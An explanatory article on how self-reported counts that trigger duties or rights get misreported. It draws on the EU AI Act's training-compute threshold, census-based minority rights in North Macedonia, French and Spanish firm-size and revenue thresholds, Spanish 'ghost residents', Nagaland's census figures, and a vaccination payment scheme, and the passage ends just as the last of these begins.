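# Misreporting when self-reported counts trigger duties or rights

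## How a self-reported count comes to trigger a duty or a right

Many legal duties and rights begin when a count of employees, residents, users or computations crosses a threshold. Often the party that the rule will bind or benefit reports the count itself. People, local governments and companies have long done this, and developers of AI models in the European Union (EU) have done so since August 2025.

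In North Macedonia, a minority that makes up at least 20% of the population gains special rights. According to the Albanian news site Exit, these include the use of its language in official correspondence and ethnic quotas for public-sector jobs. Under a rule of this kind, the town hall in a town of 10,000 people would have to answer letters in the minority's language if 2,000 residents told the census that they belonged to the minority, but not if 1,999 did.

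The EU similarly imposes extra safety duties on the developer of a large AI model once training the model has taken more than 10^25 computational operations. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the developer itself must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will.

### The parts of a trigger

Both rules have the same six parts, and so do nearly all rules of this type.

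The *reporter* is the person or body that supplies the number about itself. In the AI case, the reporter is one company, which controls the whole figure. In the town, the reporters are thousands of residents, each of whom can change the total by at most one, so deliberately shifting the result takes a campaign.

The *trigger count* is the number or classification that determines whether the duty or right applies. For the town, it is the minority's share of the population, and for the developer, it is the computation spent on training. Sometimes there is no total, and the right or burden attaches directly to an individual based on the identity they declare.

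The *counting rule* defines what is counted, for what unit and over what period. A census office, for example, must decide whether someone who has worked abroad for two years is still a resident. For AI models, the unit is hard to define because developers keep changing a model after its main training run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything the developer later does to the model as part of the same model, so the count does not restart with each new version.

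The *threshold* is the value at which the duty or right begins. It does not always settle whether the duty or right applies. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model that passes 10^25 operations is only presumed to belong in the stricter class. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may place a model in the class on other grounds.

The *consequence* is what the count triggers, such as letters in Albanian or the duties that the European Commission lists for AI developers: testing the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft.

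Finally, the *checker* is whoever has the power to test the report. A statistical office can find out whether a person exists and lives at the address on the form, but it has far less evidence for checking which group that person belongs to. For large AI models, the checker is the Commission's AI Office.

The trigger count usually stands in for something that is harder to measure. The EU's lawmakers were worried about what AI models can do, and Recital 111 of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, calls computation one of the relevant approximations for this. An approximation can go wrong even when every report is true, because a developer that finds a way to build an equally able model with half the computation may fall below the threshold.

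### What a count of training compute contains

An AI model of this kind consists largely of adjustable numbers called *parameters*, often many billions of them. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Each step of arithmetic in this process is a *floating-point operation*, or FLOP. Floating-point is the format in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part, and Article 3 of the Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers.

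*Training compute* is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which manufacturers give in operations per second, but the two differ as distance differs from speed. The European Commission gives an example using Nvidia's H100, a chip common in AI data centres, assuming that it has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half that. At this rate, one chip would take about 640 years to perform 10^25 operations, and ten thousand chips would take a little over three weeks.

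For a common type of language model there is also a shortcut that needs no information about chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 3.7% of the threshold.

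Training has stages, and each adds to the total. *Pre-training* is the long main run on a large body of data, which gives the model its general abilities. *Fine-tuning* is further training, usually much shorter, to specialise the model or improve its behaviour.

Two other practices make the total harder to calculate. *Synthetic data* is training data that an AI model has generated. Generating it takes computation before the new model trains on it, and EU lawmakers listed this in Recital 111 as part of the count. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, *parent model*. The smaller model can gain some of the parent's ability with a fraction of the computation. Whoever writes the counting rule has to decide whether to include the parent's training in the smaller model's total. Including it would add the same operations to the total of every model that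 learned from the parent, but leaving it out would let models gain ability from a parent without the count reflecting it.

The Act calls models with a wide range of uses *general-purpose AI models*. From here on, *systemic-risk model* is short for a general-purpose model that is subject to the additional safety duties. A *capability threshold* is based on ability itself rather than a stand-in for it. It requires extra safeguards when a model reaches a certain measured level in, for example, cyber attack or biology. The trigger count is then a test result, and if the developer runs the test, the developer is again the reporter.

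### Why governments rely on self-reports

It would seem safer for the government to do the counting, and sometimes it does. There are three reasons why it often does not.

The most obvious reason to rely on self-reported counts is that they save the regulator money and staff time. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models. Its evaluation unit then had 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, in The Brussels Times, describes some outside help from a panel of 60 independent experts and an online tool for whistleblowers. Under rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission can require up to the same access that the developer's own employees have. But a small staff has to choose where to use these powers,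 and using developers' notifications to decide takes the least work.

The European Commission says it chose training compute partly because the number is "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate" (a *provider*, in the Act, is roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the market). It is harder for an outsider to estimate, because they would have to find out how many chips the company used, for how long, and what share of their capacity was really in use, and none of this has to be public. The company also has to set aside computing capacity before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether the model will pass the threshold. This helps a regulator who wants early notice, but it also gives the company time to change its plans.

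The remaining reason, which applies to people, is the principle that a person's ethnic identity is what that person declares it to be. *Social Statistics and Ethnic Diversity* (Simon, Piché and Gagnon 2015) describes official ethnic categories as conventions that come out of bargaining between public authorities and social groups and then help to shape those groups. On that view, there is no hidden true value for a better instrument to measure. An official who overruled the answers would be assigning identities. *Consociationalism and the politics of the census in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (Cooley 2020) recalls research on how states did this through colonial censuses, imposing their own classifications on the people they ruled. Some governments avoid the problem by not asking about ethnicity, which means their censuses cannot trigger an ethnic right. In a survey of 138 countries around the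 year 2000, included in the volume by Simon and colleagues, 37% had no ethnic question of any form in the census.

### Four responses to a threshold

Suppose a law requires every firm with 50 or more employees to set up a works council, and firms report their own headcount. Four firms would rather not have a council.

- The first has 49 employees and work for a fiftieth, but does not hire. It reports 49. This is a *real response*: an actual change in size or behaviour, truthfully reported.
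- Another employs 53 people and reports 49. This is a *misreport*: the reporter knows, or could easily find out, that the report is wrong under the counting rule.
- A third has 49 people on its payroll and four more from a temping agency. The law is silent on agency workers, so the firm leaves them out and reports 49. This is a *favourable reading* of an ambiguous counting rule.
- The last firm sends no report, which is a *refusal to be counted*.

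A *boycott* is an organised refusal to take part. *North Macedonia, the census does not quell the controversy*, published by Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso, a research and news centre on south-east Europe, reports that some residents boycotted the country's 2021 census because they thought it was rigged.

Three of the four firms reported the same number. If many firms behave like them, the inspectorate will receive suspiciously many reports of 48 and 49 and few of 50 and 51. Economists call this excess of reports just on the favourable side of a threshold *bunching*. It is good evidence that firms care about the threshold, but an inspector cannot use it alone to identify which firms have lied.

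The legal difference between these cases is clear in principle. The firm that did not hire has broken no rule, so lawmakers who dislike the result have to change the threshold or make obligations rise less sharply there. An audit and a fine are appropriate for the firm with 53 employees. A fine is harder to justify for the firm with the agency workers, since nobody had told it that those workers count, and a clearer rule is the better remedy. Refusing to answer is illegal only if there was a duty to answer.

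It is not always clear whether a provider has misreported. An estimate can be wrong without being a misreport, and the European Commission accepts figures for training compute that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. The Commission considers it unfeasible to list everything that belongs in the count, and its guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider that departs from the guidelines may therefore be wrong, or may simply disagree with them. Silence can also amount to a misreport. Under Article 52 only providers above the threshold have to notify the Commission, so a provider that sends nothing is in effect reporting a number below it. If the true number is higher, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the provider.

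Misreporting is hardest to define when the count relies on declared identity. If the rule counts each person as whatever they declare, it is unclear what would make a declaration false, even if they changed it the week after a new right took effect.

For a statistician, the problem depends on how a firm responds to the threshold. After a real response, the data correctly show that the firm has one job fewer because of the threshold. After a misreport, the job still exists but the data are wrong, which also makes them unreliable for other purposes, such as estimating employment. Favourable readings produce figures that may each be defensible but can't be compared, because every firm has counted something slightly different.

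People who refuse to answer are rarely a random sample, so refusals can change a group's measured share. In the earlier example of a town of 10,000, if 1,950 residents belong to the minority, their share is 19.5%, too low to trigger the language right. If 300 members of the majority boycott the census and the office counts only those who took part, the minority's share becomes 1,950 out of 9,700, or 20.1%, and the right begins. If the 300 had instead skipped only the ethnicity question and the office had kept them in the total, the share would have stayed at 19.5%.

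### Which way the error should lean

Incentives alone suggest, as a first guess, that reporters will tend to underreport the count when crossing the threshold brings a duty and overreport it when crossing brings a right. This tendency varies somewhat with the type of reporter.

| Reporter | The trigger brings a duty | The trigger brings a right |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Too low: people hide or change an identity that carries a burden | Too high, though one answer hardly moves a group's total |
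| Public body | Too low, where the duty falls on its own budget | Too high, where each extra resident brings money or seats |
| Company | Too low, and the company controls the whole count | Too high for a benefit with a minimum size; too low for one reserved for small firms |

The same count can trigger both a right and a duty. When a minority's numbers give it the right to use its language, the town hall has a duty to provide for it, so the minority benefits from an overcount and the town hall from an undercount. Exit describes suspicions of both in North Macedonia, where many Albanians believe that the authorities want to play their numbers down, while some Macedonians thought that Albanians wanted to inflate them.

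People also have motives beyond the duties and rights that a count triggers. Cooley distinguishes an instrumental motive in a census, the pursuit of entitlements, from a symbolic one, the wish for recognition and for the standing that numbers give. Someone may declare a minority identity even in a town where the minority is far below the 20% threshold. Companies can have mixed motives too. A developer that advertises its model as one of the most powerful may not mind being in the class with the strictest duties.

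The distance between the true count and the threshold matters as much as the direction of the misreporting. If the threshold is 10^25 operations, a developer whose model took 10^26 to train would have to leave out nine tenths of them to reach it, and few interpretations of any counting rule would allow that. A developer whose model took 1.1 × 10^25 would only have to leave out a tenth to fall below it.

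## Why company reports gather just below a threshold

Whether a company accepts a duty, misreports or stays small depends largely on the cost of each option. These costs also explain why so many reports fall just below the threshold and not far below it.

### When a false report pays

Take a company that has crossed a threshold and now owes a duty that costs K. If it reports truthfully, it pays K. If it reports a number below the threshold, it pays a concealment cost c, for example to keep a second set of books. With probability p an inspector detects the lie, and the company must then carry out the duty after all and pay a penalty F on top. On average, lying costs c + p(K + F). This is less than K, so that the false report pays, when

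(1 − p)K > pF + c

The left side is the part of the duty the company can expect to avoid, and the right side is the expected penalty for trying to avoid it.

Suppose the duty costs K = 100, the penalty is F = 500 and concealment costs c = 20. If inspectors detect 10% of false reports, a company that lies expects to save 90 at a cost of 50 + 20 = 70, so it gains by lying. If they detect 15%, it expects to save 85 at a cost of 75 + 20 = 95, so it does better to report honestly. The break-even detection rate is (K − c)/(K + F) = 80/600, or about 13%. With a penalty of 250, it would be about 23%. A heavy maximum fine, in an AI law or any other, can therefore fail to deter false reports if detection is unlikely enough.

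When crossing the threshold brings a right worth B, the incentive is reversed. An honest reporter below the threshold gets nothing, while one who falsely claims to be above it gets B unless an inspector finds out. Lying is worthwhile when (1 − p)B > pF + c. This applies, for example, to a town hall that could get a larger grant by listing absent residents. The formula assumes that a reporter who is caught must give the benefit back. If the reporter may keep it, the condition loosens to B > pF + c, and with the same numbers the break-even detection rate rises from 13% to 16%.

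Economists have reasoned about tax evasion in this way since Allingham and Sandmo published their model of it in 1972. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, adapt the model to companies that hide revenue. If a company hides an amount u and the tax rate is t, it saves tu in tax, which takes the place of K. The penalty is a fraction θ of the tax evaded, so F is θtu. This is a correction that Yitzhaki made to the original model in 1974, because most countries set penalties in proportion to the tax and not to the hidden income. The expected gain from hiding u is then

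tu × [1 − δ(1 + θ)] − κ(u)

where δ is the probability of detection and κ(u) the cost of concealment. This is the same inequality in different letters. What their model adds is that δ and κ both grow with the amount hidden, and grow faster the more the company hides. Every hidden sale to another business is one more sale that the buyer may have entered in its own books, where an auditor can find it.

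If detection works like this, a company that owes a duty at a threshold has good reason to lie as little as possible. A tax evader saves more by hiding more, but a firm with 53 employees that wants to escape a duty starting at 50 saves the same amount whether it reports 49 or 39. Reporting 49 is safer because 39 is harder to defend.

A company that stays small gives up the profit it would have made by growing. In the example above, with a detection rate of 10%, lying costs 80 on average and complying costs 100. A company that would lose 30 by staying small therefore stays small, while one that would lose 90 grows and lies. If the detection rate rises to 15%, lying costs 110, so the second company stays small too, because that is now its cheapest option. Better checking can thus lead a company to actually stay small instead of misreporting its size. This makes the statistics more accurate,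 but nobody gets the works council or other benefit that the duty was meant to provide.

### Measuring the excess

To find out how many companies respond to a threshold, economists compare the reports they see with those they would expect if the threshold did not exist. Here is an invented example for a duty that begins at 50 employees:

| Employees reported | 47 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
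| Firms expected | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Firms observed | 200 | 230 | 290 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 |

The expected numbers come from the rest of the distribution. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez sort companies into narrow size bands, count the companies in each band, and fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands around the threshold. They then extend the curve across this gap. In the example, 120 more companies than expected report 48 or 49, and 120 fewer than expected report 50 to 52. These two numbers should match because the surplus companies are the ones missing from the higher bands. They therefore set the width of the gap by moving its upper edge outward until the number of missing companies roughly equals the surplus.

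Dividing the surplus by the expected number of firms per band gives the average response, here 120/200 = 0.6 employees. That average includes firms that did not react. At 50 employees, 140 of the 200 expected firms remain, so about 70% seem not to have reacted. The other 30% must account for the whole response, so their average reduction is at least 0.6/0.3 = 2 employees. It is at most three, because no firms are missing above 52.

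The method works only if the curve would have been smooth without the threshold and the threshold caused no company to close. If several rules begin at the same value, as in France, the method gives only their combined effect.

The sizes along the top of the table are the ones firms reported, so even a perfectly fitted curve cannot separate firms that really changed their size from firms that misreported it. Separating them requires a second measurement of the same firms, or another figure that honest and dishonest firms would report differently.

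### France: 50 employees

French firms with 50 or more employees have had to set up a works council (an elected body that represents the staff) and a health and safety committee, share profits with their employees and meet several other obligations. Far more firms declare 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this pattern to estimate what the obligations cost the French economy. They used the tax returns of all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million a year, and their main estimates are for manufacturing. In most countries, the number of firms falls with size according to a *power law*, which appears as a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. In the French returns, the line breaks at 50 employees, with a bulge just below 50, a valley from 50 to about 58,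 and then a lower line parallel to the first. The economists attribute the bulge to firms that stay small to avoid the obligations, and the lower line to larger firms that employ fewer people because each employee costs them more.

They calculate from the size of that drop that the obligations cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. If wages could fall freely to compensate employers, the economy would lose about 1.3% of GDP. French minimum wages and unions limit how far wages fall, so they estimate the loss at 3.4% of GDP, with about 140,000 jobs lost. Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, fitted a different model to the break at 50 and found a much smaller burden, equal to a one-off cost of about a year's average salary plus a payroll tax of 0.04%. They estimate that removing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less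 than 0.3%. The two studies measure somewhat different losses, but the gap is wide enough to show that the estimates depend heavily on the model.

Both studies measured firm size by the headcounts in tax returns. Garicano and colleagues allowed for random errors in these headcounts and considered whether firms might be lying, but doubted that this could explain much. They argued that workers are harder to hide than revenue because they are physically present and have contracts and pension rights. France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Other figures, which a firm had no reason to falsify, also changed near the threshold. Annual hours per worker rose from about 1,650 to 1,710 just below it, and investment per worker rose too, as if firms were getting more work out of their staff to avoid hiring. This last argument is weaker than it looks,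 because a firm that leaves employees out of its headcount also raises any figure divided by that headcount.

French firms could report a headcount below the threshold on their tax form without hiding any employees from the social security system. They also file a payroll declaration that lists every employee with the dates and hours worked, which the system uses to calculate contributions and pensions. Mistakes in this declaration can bring heavy fines. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, used these records to recount each firm's staff under the tax form's definition, which is the average number of employees on the last day of each quarter. The spike at 49 disappears in the recount.

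*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022), a longer paper by three of the four economists, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, gives the details for 2002 to 2015. Most firms miscount their staff even when nothing depends on the number, and only 10% to 20% declared exactly the number in the recount. About half of firms well below the threshold declared too few employees, but near 50 employees that share rises to about 70%. The size of the lies also fits the incentive. The share of firms that leave out exactly one employee jumps at a true size of 50, the share that leave out exactly two jumps at 51, and so on, with each omission just large enough to bring the firm down to 49. The pattern is fainter but still visible among firms that leave out more than 20.

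Random errors in the payroll records probably don't explain why the recount doesn't show the spike at 49 employees. If many firms really had 49 employees, such errors would move some of them up to 50, where they would appear to have left out one employee, and others down to 48, where they would appear to have added one. Askenazy and colleagues find a jump in apparent underreporting at 50 but no jump in apparent overreporting at 48. They also tried to reproduce their results by adding random errors to a distribution with a true spike at 49, and could not.

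#### Why the lie was nearly free

Almost every term on the cost side of the formula was close to zero. The headcount on the tax form generally did not affect a firm's tax, so errors brought no fine and tax inspectors did not look for them. Labour inspectors focused mainly on undeclared work and safety. Askenazy and colleagues went through thousands of pages of the inspectorate's reports and found no sign that it checked company size. The many inspectors whom Garicano and colleagues had counted were looking for workers missing from the payroll, but the workers left out of the headcount on the tax form were still on the payroll.

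A firm could save a considerable amount by staying below the threshold. Staff representatives in a firm of 50 were entitled to up to 1,080 paid hours a year, worth about 21,600 euros at the average hourly cost of 20 euros. The works council also received a budget of 0.2% of the wage bill. The paper puts this at 29,000 euros, but that seems to be a mistake, since 0.2% of the wage bill for 50 employees at roughly 29,000 euros each is 2,900 euros. Profit-sharing was a further cost. Some managers may have cared less about the money than about having to share control.

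The headcount on a firm's tax form could influence whether it had a works council, even though labour law used a different count. The legal count was in full-time equivalents and included agency workers, and a firm was obliged to have a council only if this count had exceeded the threshold for 12 months out of three years. Firms did not have to declare this figure, and employees could not work it out because they had no access to their colleagues' contracts and hours. An auditor appointed by the works council could see all the data, but this did not help employees who were still trying to get a council. The tax headcount, however, was filed with the commercial courts and available online, so a trade union looking for firms that ought to have a council could find those that had declared 50 or more.

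The figures for works councils fit this explanation. Among single-site firms, the share that have a council or have tried to elect one rises from about 25% to 60% as the declared headcount passes 49. When Askenazy and colleagues sort the same kind of firms by full-time equivalents, the count the law used, there is almost no jump at 50. Payments under profit-sharing schemes follow the same pattern. In practice, the duty was triggered by the declared headcount, which the law did not mention for this purpose and nobody checked.

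A firm with 53 employees that writes 49 on its tax form has misreported under that form's definition, but it may still be right that it does not owe its staff a works council, if enough of the 53 work part-time. Even experts can disagree about the legal count. In a profit-sharing dispute that reached France's highest civil court in 2017, the works council's auditor calculated that the firm had 50.31 employees in November 2004, while the employer's auditor calculated 49.98. Their figures were 50.00 and 49.67 for January 2005, and 50.14 and 49.33 for March. The court accepted the higher figures.

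#### What remains of the cost estimates

If the spike at 49 consists of false reports, the firms in it have not stayed small, and estimates that assume the threshold held back their growth are too high. Payroll data also suggest that their growth was not held back, since firms that declare 48 or 49 employees do not go on to hire noticeably fewer people than firms that declare slightly more. Askenazy and colleagues also compared firms with 50 to 54 employees that declared fewer than 50 with firms of the same size that did not. The two groups grew at similar rates afterwards, but the under-reporting firms had been growing much faster before, so the comparison does not rule out an effect of the threshold on them. Ten years later, the under-reporting firms were almost as likely as the others to declare 50 or more, which suggests that most had used the false figure to postpone the duty rather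 than escape it for good.

Garicano and colleagues, however, derive the larger estimate mainly from the lower line beyond the threshold rather than from the spike alone, and hiding a few employees cannot explain a shortage of firms with several hundred. They also reported a break at 50 in payroll data, though a less clear one, and similar costs. Askenazy and colleagues see no break in those data in any year they studied. The two teams used different samples, one mainly of manufacturers and the other of private firms in general, and neither paper settles the disagreement. The evidence that many firms misreported is strong. How many others really stayed small is still uncertain, but it is probably far fewer than the tax returns suggest.

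### Spain: six million euros of revenue

In Spain, crossing the threshold brings closer inspection but no new duty. In 1995 the tax authority set up a unit for large taxpayers, which monitors companies that report more than 6 million euros in annual revenue and has more auditors per company than the rest of the authority. Tax rates and filing rules are the same on both sides of the threshold, so in the formula p jumps there and K does not change. Because the unit selects companies by reported revenue, a company can lower its chance of an audit by under-reporting its revenue, which is also the figure an audit would examine.

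Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez studied the accounts that companies filed between 1995 and 2007, using a dataset that covers more than 80% of registered businesses with revenue between 3 and 9 million euros. More companies than expected reported revenue just under the threshold of 6 million euros. On average, companies near the threshold lowered their reported revenue by about 94,000 euros, or 1.6%. Among only those that reacted, the average reduction was between 276,000 and 520,000 euros, or 4.6% to 8.7% of revenue. The range is wide because it is hard to tell how many companies were deterred from reacting by the cost.

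Bunching was stronger among manufacturers and wholesalers than among shops, restaurants and hotels. A wholesaler's customers keep records of their purchases and claim them on their own tax returns. Above the threshold there are more auditors, so someone may compare those records with the wholesaler's, which gives the wholesaler more reason to stay below it. A restaurant's customers do not keep records of what they spent, so the restaurant can hide sales more easily and extra auditors are of little use against it.

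The economists had no equivalent of the French payroll file to show each company's true revenue, so they looked at costs. If the companies just below 6 million had really held back their sales, they would have been unusually productive, able to produce that much with less material and labour than their neighbours. Materials and wages should then both have been a smaller share of revenue just below the threshold than just above it. Wages were a smaller share, but materials were a larger share below the threshold, and that share dropped sharply above it.

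Tax evasion explains this combination better. A company that overstates its purchases of materials reduces its taxable profit and can reclaim more value-added tax, and one that pays some wages off the books saves payroll tax. Understating revenue also makes materials look larger relative to sales. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that a real response alone cannot explain the figures, though some companies may have held back sales. Their test is less direct than the French recount because it relies on assumptions about how honest companies of that size would use materials and labour. It also measures averages, so it cannot show how far any one company's report was from the truth.

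Companies under the special unit also reported higher taxable profits, about 6% against 5% below the threshold, and the gap persisted well beyond the companies close to it. The economists infer that smaller companies generally evade more tax, not only those near 6 million. The threshold has also burdened the authority, because it stayed at 6 million while prices and revenues rose. The number of companies in the unit grew from 11,107 in 1995 to 34,923 in 2007, with hardly any additional staff. When a fixed threshold determines p, p can fall for every company above the threshold as more companies cross it.

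### Companies that could lie and don't

The formula predicts more lying than there is. With almost no penalty or risk, every French firm slightly over the limit should have declared 49, but about 30% declared their true number or a higher one. About half of all firms under-report even where they have nothing to gain, so the threshold itself seems to have changed the answer of only about one firm in five.

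One reason may be that some managers dislike lying. The formula can include this dislike as a further term, m, so that a false report pays only when (1 − p)K exceeds pF + c + m. In the first example, with a detection rate of 10%, a false report was worth 20 more than an honest one. A manager who would give up more than 20 to avoid lying reports honestly. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez list honesty and fear of risk among the reasons some managers are less willing to evade than others. Askenazy and colleagues think that some managers obey the law on principle and that others don't know that a false headcount goes unpunished. They therefore decline to calculate the cost of the French obligations from the number of firms that evade them.

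But the French figures are poor evidence of how common such honesty is. Firms that declared 50 or more employees were more likely to have been above the threshold before, and a firm that already has a works council gains less by pretending to be small. Other firms may not have objected to a council.

Tax research raises a similar doubt. People in rich countries pay most of the tax they owe even though audits are rare, which Allingham and Sandmo's model does not predict. But in the experiments Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez cite, compliance was much higher for income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported to the authorities than for income that only the taxpayer reported. Letters threatening an audit changed what people declared about income that only they reported. Much of what looks like honesty may therefore depend on another report that could expose a lie.

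French firms had filed such a report themselves, the payroll declaration, but nobody was comparing it with the tax form. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that the authorities start doing so.

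## Inflating counts to gain money or seats

A reporter that gains money or seats from a larger count has reason to inflate it, unlike the French firms that left employees out of their headcounts. Such a reporter is often a public body, because governments commonly share out funds by population or need and rely on town halls and ministries to keep the records.

The checker is then usually another part of the same state, so penalties are weaker. A fine on a town hall comes out of money meant for the town's residents, and a statistical office may have no power to impose one. The checker may also depend on the people it checks. A working group of the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, lists limited autonomy and unstable budgets among the problems of national statistics offices in Africa.

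### Ghost residents in Spain

Spain's central government gives municipalities a yearly grant and distributes about three quarters of it by population. Each resident has a weight of 1 in municipalities with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants, 1.17 above 5,000, 1.3 above 20,000 and 1.4 above 50,000. When a municipality crosses a threshold, the higher weight applies to all its residents. In 2005 this meant 96 euros per head below 5,000 and 113 euros just above, so one more resident could bring a town about 5,000 × 17 = 85,000 euros a year.

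Until 1998 the Spanish government used census figures, which the national statistical office (INE) collected by visiting households. Municipalities complained that these figures were out of date, so the government switched to the population registers that municipalities keep themselves. The INE compares the registers with records of births, deaths and moves within Spain. It can correct a municipality's figure downwards but cannot punish the municipality, so anyone who suspects fraud has to go to court.

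The INE's checks missed many people who had left the country. When residents move to another Spanish town, they register there and the INE notices, but emigrants seldom tell anyone they are leaving. Town halls were supposed to check whether immigrants still lived at their addresses, but had little reason to. Some town halls also registered second-home owners who spent only part of the year in town.

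Foremny, Jofre-Monseny and Solé-Ollé (2017), in *'Ghost citizens'*, estimated how far the grant inflated the registers between 1998 and 2011. They measured bunching in the same way as the studies of company size, using bands of 50 inhabitants. Each year they found about 26 more municipalities than expected just above 5,000 residents, which adds up to 362 over the period. About 10% of the municipalities that would otherwise have reported between 3,850 and 5,000 residents crossed the threshold. The over-report averaged 62 residents across all municipalities in that range, or roughly 600 for each one that crossed the threshold.

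The economists calculate that doubling the grant per head would raise the average municipality's reported population by 1.3%. They apply this figure to the whole grant, which was 2,850 million euros in 2001, and estimate that about 40 million euros a year went to the wrong municipalities. This estimate is rough because it assumes that all municipalities respond like those with populations near 5,000. For comparison, the 2001 census cost 162 million euros, or about 16 million a year spread over a decade.

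A town can also reach 5,000 by attracting real residents, for instance by allowing more housing. Foremny and colleagues cite research by De Witte and Geys suggesting that Belgian municipalities did this near similar thresholds. In Spain the evidence points to false reports:

- The censuses of 2001 and 2011 show no cluster of municipalities just above 5,000. Of those that reported between 5,000 and 5,800 residents in January 2002, 17% had fewer than 5,000 in the census two months earlier.
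- The number of homes did not grow unusually fast near the threshold.
- The cluster shrank when checks improved. The INE made municipalities justify differences from the 2001 census, and from 2005 immigrants from outside the EU had to renew their registration every two years. The excess fell from 155 in 1998–2005 to 35 in 2006–2011. (These do not add up to 362 because the economists judged the width of the cluster by eye for each period.)

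Several other rules change at 5,000 inhabitants, including the size of the council. At 10,000 the council grows by more, but the grant per head stays the same, and there is no cluster.

Foremny and colleagues treat the census as accurate, although census-takers can miss people, especially recent immigrants. They found that registers exceeded the census by more where immigrants made up a larger share of the population, and part of that gap could be real residents whom the census missed. But missed immigrants would not explain why municipalities cluster just above 5,000 residents in the registers but not just above 10,000.

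Municipalities run by the party in national government did not over-report noticeably more than others. In Brazil, by contrast, the central government supplied the population figures for a similar grant and inflated those of municipalities run by its political allies, according to a study by Litschig that the economists cite.

### Why honest districts lose

In an audit released in 2009, the INE found nearly 15,000 ghost residents in Santa Cruz de Tenerife, a city in the Canary Islands. They made up about 7% of its population, and thousands had no valid identity document. Foremny and colleagues cite press estimates that the city had received about 40 million euros too much over ten years. The mayor of Las Palmas, the largest city on the islands, complained that his city had lost about 6.5 million as a result.

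An invented resident does not make a fixed budget any larger, so whatever one district gains, the others lose. Suppose three districts with 100,000 residents each share 30 million euros in proportion to the populations they report:

| Who adds 7% to the count | District A receives | District B receives | District C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.00 million | 10.00 million | 10.00 million |
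| A | 10.46 million | 9.77 million | 9.77 million |
| A and B | 10.22 million | 10.22 million | 9.55 million |
| A, B and C | 10.00 million | 10.00 million | 10.00 million |

C loses more each time a neighbour inflates its count. Once both neighbours have done so, C could gain 0.45 million by inflating its own, almost the same as the 0.46 million A could have gained at the start. But inflating is now less risky, because a count that grows as fast as the neighbours' does not stand out. It may also feel less dishonest, since an official who would not lie to gain an advantage may lie to recover what the district has lost. Inflation can therefore spread from one district to the next until every count is wrong and all the districts have the same money as before. If one district alone then returned to its true count, it would lose 0.45 million.

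The same can happen with seats in a legislature, since their number is usually fixed too. India redraws constituencies using census population, so a district whose count grows faster than the others' can gain seats at their expense. This competition, between tribes as well as districts, is a likely reason for the strange census record of Nagaland, a small state in north-east India.

According to The Hindu, Nagaland's population grew by 56% in the 1980s, and in the 1990s it grew faster than that of any other Indian state. In *Nagaland's demographic reckoning*, Jamir puts the 1990s growth at 64%, against 21.5% for India as a whole. According to *Nagaland's CSS ghost economy* in The Morung Express, the count then fell from 1,990,036 in 2001 to 1,978,502 in 2011, with no war, famine or epidemic to explain the decline.

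Without migration, growth of 64% in ten years would require about 50 more births than deaths per 1,000 people every year, more than any country records today. In *Nagaland's Demographic Somersault*, Agrawal and Kumar (2012) checked successive censuses against each other, against India's Sample Registration System, which continuously records births and deaths in sample areas, and against the National Family Health Survey. According to The Hindu's summary of the research, births, deaths and lawful migration cannot account for the changes between 1991 and 2011.

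The fall in Nagaland's recorded population in 2011 shows only that at least one of the counts was wrong, and the 2011 census could have missed people. But the implausible growth before the fall points to an overcount in 2001. Unlawful immigration leaves few records and could explain part of that growth, though many of the immigrants would then have had to leave by 2011, also unrecorded. Deliberate inflation is harder to show, because Nagaland has no equivalent of the Spanish threshold, where reported counts cluster exactly where funding rises. The data therefore show a large error but not who caused it.

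The state government rejected the high 2001 figure and lobbied unsuccessfully for a new census. In EastMojo's *What's at stake if Nagaland gets its census wrong again* (2026), Neiphiu Rio, who led that government, recalled that before the 2011 census it enlisted churches, tribal organisations and village councils to encourage accurate answers. The Morung Express reports that India's home secretary also warned that surveys and a biometric count would follow the census. Both may have helped, and there is no good way to separate their effects. But appealing to all the tribes at once suits the problem, because a district that stops inflating its count loses out only if the others continue.

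### Twenty dollars for each extra child

Gavi, a Geneva-based alliance that funds vaccination in poorer countries, used to pay governments $20 for each additional child vaccinated against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The same governments reported how many children had been vaccinated.

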